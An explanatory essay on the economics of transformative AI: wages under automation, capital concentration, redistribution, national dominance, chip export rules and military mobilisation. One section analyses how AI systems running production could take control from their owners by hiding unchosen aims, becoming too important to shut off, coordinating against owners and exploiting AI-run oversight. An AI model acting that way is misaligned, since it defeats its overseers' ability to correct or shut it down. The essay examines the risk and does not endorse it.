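Factories cannot make more land in the places where people most want to live. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches. But land in general is not scarce yet, since the price of a typical American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

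Social rank would stay scarce too, because only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* argues that people judge their lives mostly by comparison with others, so abundance might not make them feel well off. But this comparison could also preserve some human work, because if robots can make a perfect copy of anything, people who want to impress one another will look for things that a particular person made.

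How much work this would preserve is uncertain. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI system had the skills of the world's best therapists, knew each patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Some would, but probably fewer than now say they would. This doubt seems weaker for live music or sport, where audiences pay largely for the human performer.

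### How automation could raise wages and then lower them

An employer will pay for an extra hour of work only up to the value that hour adds. Suppose machines can do everything on a building site except the wiring. Each extra machine then makes electricians more valuable, because nothing gets finished without them. But the bricklayers and crane drivers who lost their jobs may retrain as electricians, which would push electricians' wages down. Wages rise overall only if investors add machines fast enough to keep the remaining human workers scarce.

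Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In their model every task is necessary, and a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour at any task that machines can do. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, output per worker is

Y = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²)

Here *m* is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital per worker and A is the level of technology. The wage is (1 − m)²Y²/A. These formulas hold as long as workers are scarcer than machines. When workers are no longer scarcer, output is A(K + 1) and the wage is A, which is also what one unit of capital earns.

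Korinek and Suh start with machines that can do 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per worker. The table shows what their formulas imply if technology otherwise stays the same, with the starting values set to 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital per worker | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Starting level | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | Starting level | 131 | 44 |
| 80% | Doubled | 214 | 119 |
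| 100% | Starting level | 131 | 36 |
| 100% | Doubled | 239 | 36 |

If automation outpaces investment, wages can collapse even while people still do a fifth of the tasks. Doubling the amount of capital then raises wages above their level before the fall. But once machines can do every task, extra capital raises output without raising wages, because an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

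A worker's wage in dollars can't go much higher than the cost of a machine that does the same job. A $30,000 robot that works 20 hours a day for three years costs about $1.40 an hour, before repairs, power and computing. If its owner could have earned 60% a year by investing the money elsewhere, the cost including that lost return is nearly $4 an hour. A person competing with that robot could not earn much more than $4 an hour, but goods would also be cheaper, so $4 would buy more than it does now.

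### Four scenarios for wages

Korinek and Suh simulate four possible paths.

| Scenario | What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise almost as fast as output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
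| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some remain hard | Collapse, then recover from about year nine as capital catches up |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. That rate depends on people saving 56% of output, far more than any rich country saves now.

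Some of the variations matter as much as the scenarios. If minerals or land are in fixed supply and account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years and later collapse even under business as usual, because the scarcity limits how many machines can be built. Automating research raises wages, because better technology makes everyone's work worth more. If societies reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. If some people's skills are much harder to automate than others', a shrinking minority earns more and more while most workers' pay falls.

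Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, but not about workers' share of income. In his model, a worker ends up earning the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. People still do some jobs because the economy can grow without expanding them and automating them isn't worth the computing power. Pay for these jobs stays below the cost of automating them, because otherwise companies would automate them. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

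It could take a while for machines to match the combined computing capacity of human brains. Restrepo puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. If a brain performs 10^15, eight billion brains perform 8,000 times as many as the world's computers, so computing capacity would have to double 13 times to match them.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. Korinek and Suh's result differs because their model starts from a different economy. Restrepo's workers produced their old output with skill alone, so they can take everything they need into the zone. Korinek and Suh's workers also used machines, and full automation roughly triples the income from each unit of capital, so they could no longer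 afford to rent their old equipment. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if workers need other scarce resources, although he expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful. Real workers do need equipment, land and energy, so his proof offers only weak assurance that their wages would not fall.

The transition could also be harder for some people than for others. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as workers move between tasks. If computing is plentiful and better software arrives in jumps, employers could automate the last task in an occupation almost overnight. Workers in that occupation would then suddenly lose the premium they had earned as the only ones able to do the work.

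### Inherited capital and inequality

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate in fewer hands because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people built more factories, workers became scarce. Wages rose and each factory earned less, which limited inequality. If robots can staff the factories, this no longer happens.

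Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. It would probably be more unequal, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which don't help make robots or chips. Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 as an example of where the income Gini might settle if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

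Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two equally rich families live off their capital, and one reinvests 90% of its returns while the other reinvests 60%. At a return of 5% a year, the first family is about a third richer after 20 years. At 50% a year, it is almost nine times as rich. New entrepreneurs now sometimes overtake families with old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect that to end once AI systems start the new companies and existing owners own the AI systems. Large investors also have better access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000.

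Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of income could fall a long way without ever reaching zero. It would reach zero only if machines could replace people perfectly or if capital grew without limit. Capital would grow without limit only if returns always covered both the value machines lose to obsolescence and the return savers want, and rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year.

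At first, machines in a fully automated economy could probably earn that much. Binder's growth rates of 59 to 95% a year already allow for wear and loss of value, though Binder assumes these happen more slowly than Albrecht does for AI hardware. Albrecht's point about "forever" is stronger, since energy use on Earth cannot keep doubling for long. But if land or energy became the limit, its owners would collect the income, and workers might get no more of it than before.

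Stratechery doubts that ownership would matter if robots could satisfy every material desire. In his blog post *Dos Capital*, Zvi responds to similar faith in markets by arguing that low prices don't help a person with no income. He doesn't see inequality as the main problem, though, because a very small tax could support everyone if voters could still impose one. He thinks Trammell and Patel assume too much, including that property rights will last, that people will stay in charge of governments, and that people rather than AI systems will own the capital.

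### Ways of sharing the gains

Governments now rely heavily on taxing work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI usage, quotes a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes could raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 40% of GDP when capital earns a third of income, but only 9% when capital earns nine-tenths.

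Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main policy options. They expect AI software to become abundant and the machines that run it to become scarce, so most income would eventually go to the owners of chips, robots and other equipment. Policies that reach those owners should work best in the long run. The table also includes some points from Trammell and Patel.

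| Policy | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax capital and pay everyone cash | Revenue rises as income shifts to owners | Owners can invest abroad or save less |
| Tax consumption and pay everyone cash | A constant rate doesn't discourage saving | It misses output that AI systems use for purposes other than human consumption |
| Give everyone shares | Payments grow with the capital stock | People must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would concentrate again |
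| Sell permits to build robots and chips | Companies pay before they build, so evasion is harder | Governments have to monitor construction closely |
| Tax land and natural resources | Owners cannot move them abroad | They earn only about 5% of income today |
| Tax AI usage | It could raise money early on | Software's share of income shrinks later |

The public could get its shares in several ways. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists proposals for state investment funds, clauses that commit companies to share exceptional profits, and taxes that AI companies would pay in shares. Growiec and colleagues favour broad share ownership, partly because owners would have less reason to hide or move their capital than under a heavy tax.

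A tax on capital could hurt workers while wages still matter. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax and the government takes half of their returns, a machine has to earn 10% before tax to be worth building. Companies then buy fewer machines, and Albrecht points out that workers with less equipment earn lower wages. An international agreement could stop owners from moving their capital, but it couldn't force them to save. Once machines can do everything, the wage in Korinek and Suh's model no longer depends on how much capital there is, so a capital tax could slow growth but wouldn't lower wages.

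Higher returns would also make capital easier to move between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a 5% return, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. If a country's AI comes from abroad, foreigners may also come to own most of its capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a model in which foreign owners of AI receive an eighth of output and end up owning about 70% of the capital stock.

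If governments could collect the money, even a modest share of output would eventually fund generous payments. US output is roughly $90,000 per person. The table shows what each person would receive, in today's prices, if the government divided 10% of output equally and the population stayed the same.

| Growth in output | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $9,000 | $9,900 | $11,000 |
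| 10% a year | $9,000 | $14,500 | $23,300 |
| Doubling every 20 months | $9,000 | $72,000 | $576,000 |

A small tax would be less adequate than it looks in the bottom row, because most of the extra output would be goods that machines can make. The payment would buy plenty of furniture but far less seaside housing or time with a human teacher. It would also start at only $9,000 a year, too little for somebody who loses their job in the first year. If the economy reinvested half of its output, a tenth of output would be a fifth of everything available to consume. Worldwide, output is only about $14,000 per person, so the same share would start at $1,400 a year.

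### Would governments still need their citizens?

All these policies will work only if governments want to share the gains. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If robots produced the wealth and did the fighting, that need would disappear. Binder compares the result to a state funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore the population.

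Evidence from oil states supports part of this. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil producers differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries and started to keep most of the profits.

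Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Oil may therefore do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies, which is somewhat reassuring for countries that are democratic when automation arrives. But the comparison could understate the danger, because rulers of oil states still need soldiers who will obey orders, and a ruler with a robot army would not.

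Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. People can have power because they are able to cause destruction, as well as because production needs them, and technology may make more people able to cause it. Redistribution should also be easier to justify when most wealth is inherited and high pay is no longer needed to encourage work. Zvi doubts that people would keep any such leverage, since machines would also be better at violence and at preventing it. Even if they did, a government might respond to dangerous citizens with surveillance instead of concessions. Laws and widely held shares seem a more promising protection, if they are in place before people lose their bargaining power.

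*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI as a separate risk from a takeover by AI itself. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These measures would make it harder for one company or leader to control everything, though they would not stop several governments from ignoring their own citizens.

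### Could AI systems take control of production?

AI systems that ran most factories might gain power over the factories' owners. Growiec and colleagues describe two ways this could start. Companies might hand over more and more decisions to AI because competitors that did so were more profitable, or AI systems might seize control by force. Even if the law did not let AI systems own anything, they could act through companies or people who held property for them.

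AI-controlled companies could come to own a large share of capital without theft, by reinvesting more of their proceeds than human owners do. Suppose they started with 1% of all capital, reinvested everything and grew at a continuous rate of 60% a year, while human-owned capital grew at 30% because its owners consumed half the proceeds. The AI-controlled companies would hold half of all capital after about 15 years. Growiec and colleagues think the two sides might then come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI systems might stop respecting human property.

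However, AI systems could run a factory without controlling it. A human manager may run a company for decades without being able to keep its profits, because the owners can dismiss the manager and the courts will back them. To gain lasting power, AI systems would have to pursue aims their owners did not choose, and either hide this or become too important to switch off. Enough of them would also have to act together to prevent other AI systems from helping the owners.

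None of this follows from automation alone. The assumption that owners could not switch the systems off becomes more plausible as automation spreads, because a country that depended on AI for its food, power and defence could not do so without great harm. Owners might also not notice a problem in time if other AI systems did most of the checking. A shutdown would be less harmful if people could still run essential services, but companies that paid to maintain that ability would be at a disadvantage to those that didn't, so governments would probably have to require it.

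## Could one country outgrow all the others?

If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same, however fast they grow. The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain. If both countries doubled their output every year for a decade, the United States would still produce eight times as much. An industrial explosion would therefore let one country outgrow the others only if it started earlier, reinvested more, or grew at a rate that rose with its size.

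### How growth could widen a lead

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson concentrates on the last of these possibilities. If extra output pays for more machine workers and more research, growth can become superexponential, and a larger economy then grows faster because it is larger. The essay uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals *k* times output. If *k* is 0.001 and two economies start with outputs of 30 and 20, the larger one grows by 3% a year at first and the smaller one by 2%.

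| Years from the start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

The smaller economy follows the larger one's path 16.7 years later. That delay matters little when growth is 3% a year, but a great deal when output doubles every few months. The equation gives infinite output for the larger economy a few months after year 33, so the last row is not a realistic forecast. But a lead could become overwhelming well before growth got that fast. Forethought calculates that a country 14 years ahead would produce 128 times as much as its follower once output doubled every two years.

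### Trade and foreign suppliers

In the equation, each economy grows entirely on its own resources. In practice countries trade, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

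AI might lift a single country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would reach 73%, and the same relative growth would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half, so it is weak evidence that one country could produce more than the rest of the world combined.

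An alliance would need less growth than a single country to produce more than half of world output. By the essay's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half, but they would fall below half if any one of them left.

No country makes everything it needs for growth. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch firm ASML knows about printing advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, and a government determined to dominate might accept the delay. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to get better terms.

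The weak point is the assumption that both sides would lose equally. Suppose a country with 60% of world output relied more on imports than its rivals did. If its output fell to a sixth while theirs fell to a third, its share would drop to 43%, and the others could outgrow it.

### Copying the leader

Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others, helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. Forethought considers diffusion the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest.

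Preventing the technology from spreading would be hard. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question. That alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Companies can also train their own models on the output of rivals' models, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

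Companies in the leading country would want to sell abroad. If an American firm sells an advanced machine tool to a German manufacturer, the firm earns the profit, but the country loses some of its technological lead. For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many sales that would have made Americans richer.

Much of the new production might also take place abroad from the start. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and manual workers would be in other countries. Those companies might profit most by using their AI to direct workers in German factories, for example, as they built robots. The robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax what they produced. German manufacturers might keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed for their business. An AI company with no competitors could charge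 much more, and might instruct its systems not to help anyone copy its designs.

Members of a bloc that excluded the rest of the world might also worry that the bloc itself would split. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of output, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first split. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold an alliance together, and that the government of a single country could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Governments can probably prevent such a breakaway, but ideology seems a weaker bond, since democracies often restrict trade with one another.

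Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try. He is unsure how quickly technology would spread after automation, or how hard any government would work to stop it.

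### Could a small country do it?

Some critics of the essay think a small country could outgrow all the others if it were far enough ahead in AI. If AI made its technology advance 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers who took its robots apart would still work at human speed, so the design would be obsolete before they had copied it. Spying would also become harder, because few people would know the secrets. One critic argues that even Israel could outgrow the world this way, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. It could sell software, drugs and films, and spend the proceeds on minerals and machinery.

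Davidson replies that other countries would have their own AI or rent it from the leader, and that AI would speed up copying as much as invention. A supplier such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and sell to the second-placed country instead. But he accepts that six months could be too large a gap to close if AI improved quickly enough. Much then depends on how many factories the leader could add before the others caught up.

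The next table shows the share of world output a country would reach if its output kept doubling at a steady pace during its lead while other countries' output stayed the same.

| Time to double | Starts at 1%, six-month lead | Starts at 1%, two-year lead | Starts at 25%, six-month lead | Starts at 25%, two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.4% | 4% | 32% | 57% |
| Four months | 3% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
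| One month | 39% | Over 99% | 96% | Over 99% |

If a small country's output doubled once a year, roughly Binder's central estimate, its economy would still be small after two years. To reach half of world output within six months, it would have to double its output about every four weeks. Binder calculates that better production methods would allow a doubling only every four to eight months. A country the size of the United States could reach half of world output with yearly doublings and a 19-month lead. Even this estimate is optimistic, because electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time in Binder's investment plan.

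Davidson did a similar calculation for a single company. If it began with $1 trillion of physical capital and had a nine-month lead, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every four months, it would have less than $5 trillion at the end of the lead. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world.

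### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the competition in more detail. A country has such an advantage when its lead reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up.

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have to run it and, in some versions, how much other capital they have. The follower can narrow these gaps by imitating and investing, but each gap can also widen another. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

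When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β measures how much a lead in the use of AI adds to the lead in quality each year, and ρ measures the effect of quality on use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both rates are 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, but falls further behind if they are both 0.3. The lead also grows if better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself.

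Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each covers 20 years and gives the leader a head start of three months to two years. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Speed at which investment adjusts | Follower catches up | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
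|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

Where the lead grows but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of real outcomes. One range runs from the quality gap closing by 30% a year on its own to it widening by 50% a year. If the draws were spread evenly across that range, about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations assumed a lead in AI that widens on its own. Of those, 1,942 (about 78%) ended with a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did, nearly all because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. The model therefore gives much less support to the idea that a country could dominate through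 investment and wide use of AI alone.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. A strong attempt to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases where the AI lead did not widen by itself, but in only 12% where it did. Restricting the use of the leader's AI in other countries worked much less well, preventing the gap in 19% and under 1% of these cases, respectively.

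Earlier responses by the follower generally worked better. In the model, the logarithm of the income ratio grows roughly exponentially once a lead takes off. If the logarithm grows at 30% a year, a twofold lead becomes 100-fold in 6.3 years and a fivefold lead in 3.5. A response that halves this growth rate doubles the time remaining, so the follower gains about six years if it acts when the lead is twofold, but only three and a half if it waits until the lead is fivefold. But a follower that acts early cannot yet tell whether the lead would have faded anyway.

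A summary of the research, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years when AI speeds up its own improvement and 14.5 years when it does not. In a few simulations, the gap reached 100-fold in three years.

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour. When he relaxes this assumption in an appendix, one country could still become dominant, though the timing changes. But the appendix mostly considers elasticities of substitution above one. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the tasks that still needed people would limit the leader's advantage until machines could do them too. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods, so it doesn't test whether other countries could keep up by trading with one another.

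### How earlier leads eroded

Britain tried to protect its lead in the Industrial Revolution by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned how the machines worked as an apprentice, still left for the United States in 1789 and had a cotton mill running there within two years. By the historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, while the American share rose from 15% to 32%. In the 1980s, Japanese firms overtook the once-dominant American companies in worldwide semiconductor sales.

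Not every country caught up. Bairoch estimated that China and India together made over half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 but about 8% in 1900. Historians call the growing gap between the industrialising countries and the rest the Great Divergence. New methods spread to Germany and the United States within decades, but took more than a century to transform China.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper from January, raises but does not settle the question of whether AI will cause a second divergence. It leaves out AI that could do everything people can, so it contains little about deep automation. It also promotes the administration's goal of American dominance in AI.

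The paper gives mixed evidence on whether one country could outgrow all the others. Many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. American companies attracted 12 times as much private AI investment as Chinese ones in 2024. Yet seven countries had AI models among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity. This looks more like the first Great Divergence, in which several countries advanced and many fell behind, than like one country outgrowing all the others.

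At its past pace, the spread of technology between countries may also be too slow to stop one country from outgrowing the others in an industrial explosion. The United States took about a century to overtake Britain. If output doubled every year, a country only ten years behind the leader would produce about a thousandth as much.

### American and Chinese strengths

The United States leads in AI, while China leads in the industries that an automated economy would need to expand most. The investment figures below and the US share of computing come from the Council of Economic Advisers. The other figures are rounded.

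| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Share of world AI computing capacity, 2025 | 74% | About 15% |
| Share of world manufacturing | About 17% | Nearly 30% |
| Steel production, 2024 | 80 million tonnes | 1 billion tonnes |
| Electricity generation, 2024 | 4,400 terawatt-hours | 10,000 terawatt-hours |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |

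The investment gap is smaller than it looks, because China's government was expected to spend another $56 billion on AI in 2025. The computing shares are uncertain too, since the data behind them covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

Construction, machinery and metals make up far more of Binder's fastest-growing economy than computing and robot making. China therefore has a large advantage in what would have to be built, but a country needs capable AI before this growth can start. If the United States automated first and its industry doubled every year, it would match China's present manufacturing output in about nine months, but matching its steel output would take more than three and a half years. China could also expand sooner after getting the technology, because it builds factories much faster than most Western countries.

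Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to human-level AI. China's existing factories are a stronger reason to take this possibility seriously than its form of government. America's allies would reduce China's manufacturing advantage, particularly Japan, which makes many of the world's industrial robots. The Council of Economic Advisers describes Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar.

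### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad that were free to buy the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS 2026).

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot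 avoid the rule by dividing the work among several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The rule could slow Chinese AI companies considerably, since Chinese developers have trained almost all of their models on American hardware, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. But earlier controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a model in January 2025 that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. The rule also restricts only computing power, so a Chinese manufacturer could still buy an American robot and copy its design.

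A country trying to outgrow the world would also have to control robots, machine tools and the designs of new factories. Unlike the most advanced chips, these come from thousands of firms. China could respond with export controls of its own. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which some chips require, and refines most of the rare earths used in robot motors. It has restricted exports of both.

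### Resources in space

An economic lead on Earth might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of technology and energy, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Forethought argues that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space before others caught up. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be far richer than all the others.

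Expansion into space might not change countries' shares. If a country with 60% of world output claimed 60% of the solar system, its share would stay the same. It would still benefit, because other countries could no longer catch up just by matching its technology. To increase its share, it would need some advantage from arriving first.

Machines that reproduced themselves in space could let one country outgrow the others. If two countries sent equal amounts of equipment and each stock doubled every year, a country that started five years earlier would have 32 times as much equipment as the other. It could then occupy about 97% of the available sites before they ran out. The 1980 NASA study assumed that its lunar factory would double every year, but nobody has built such a system.

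Rivals would also have good reason to object before the first country had claimed much. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, though it is less clear about who may own extracted materials. Forethought suggests that the leader might win acceptance by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. Those countries would have to trust that promise for as long as the leader controlled nearly all the energy.

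## Would faster growth change the balance of military power?

A country whose economy grew faster than its rivals' could afford more weapons, but it would have to make them and learn to fight with them before its wealth changed the military balance. How long this takes depends on the weapon.

| Weapon | Period | Yearly output at the start | Yearly output at the end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
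| American military aircraft | 1940 to 1944 | 6,000 | 96,000 | 1 year |
| Ukrainian drones | 2022 to 2024 | A few thousand | About 2 million | About 3 months |
| American 155 mm artillery shells | Early 2022 to early 2025 | 170,000 | 480,000 | 2 years |

American aircraft makers doubled their output about once a year on average, the pace Binder expects of a whole automated economy. Most of the growth came early, with output roughly tripling in 1941 but rising only about 12% in 1944. The makers could expand this quickly because the country diverted resources from almost everything else. Military spending rose from under 2% of GDP to about 40%, while total output grew by roughly three-quarters. Even so, new plants took time to build up production. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach a rate of about one bomber per working hour until 1944.

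In the war in Ukraine, drone output has grown far faster than shell output because drones and shells depend on different industries. Small workshops can assemble a drone for a few hundred dollars from commercial parts, many of them Chinese. Shells need heavy presses and explosives plants, and Western countries closed many of theirs after the Cold War. The US Army fell well behind its goal of making 100,000 shells a month by late 2025. In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 3 million shells a year, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine, even though NATO's combined economy was more than 20 times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates.

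An automated economy could probably switch to making weapons faster than a service economy can, because more of it would already be heavy industry. A factory that makes motors and batteries for robots could also make them for drones, but explosives would still need their own plants.

### Armies without workers or soldiers

Military planners helped develop the method behind Binder's growth estimates. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Planners worried about the Soviet Union then used the tables to study how quickly industry could mobilise again.

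During the Second World War, factories and armies competed for the same people. In 1945, about 12 million of 140 million Americans were in uniform. Binder argues that automation would remove the limit that population sets on both, since machines would make the weapons and increasingly operate them. A small country with automated industry could then field more firepower than a populous country without it. Many countries have enough raw materials for a very large industrial base.

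An early start would matter more than a large population. If two economies of equal size each double every year and one starts two years earlier, it produces four times as much as the other for as long as the lead lasts. Old stockpiles would matter little, because in an economy that doubles every year and spends a constant share of output on arms, half of all the weapons ever made are less than a year old.

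The fourfold figure applies only once growth has reached full speed. If the whole economy took four years to double, as electricity output does at the start of Binder's transition plan, a country with a two-year lead would have an economy only 1.4 times as large as its rival's. But output of machinery and metals, which matters more for weapons, would grow faster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a related case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that relies more on new technology. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then mass-produce the new weapons, including billions of drones. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological lead he attributes to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.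 In the 100-hour ground campaign, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks from those numbers. The coalition had months to assemble its forces, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground campaign. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the technology did so much damage partly because Iraqi troops were badly trained. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

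### What nuclear weapons change

The political scientist James Fearon discusses this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. His main example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. In earlier centuries, such a country could not have resisted a great power without a strong ally. Now even the United States would hesitate to invade, because North Korea could destroy cities in response.

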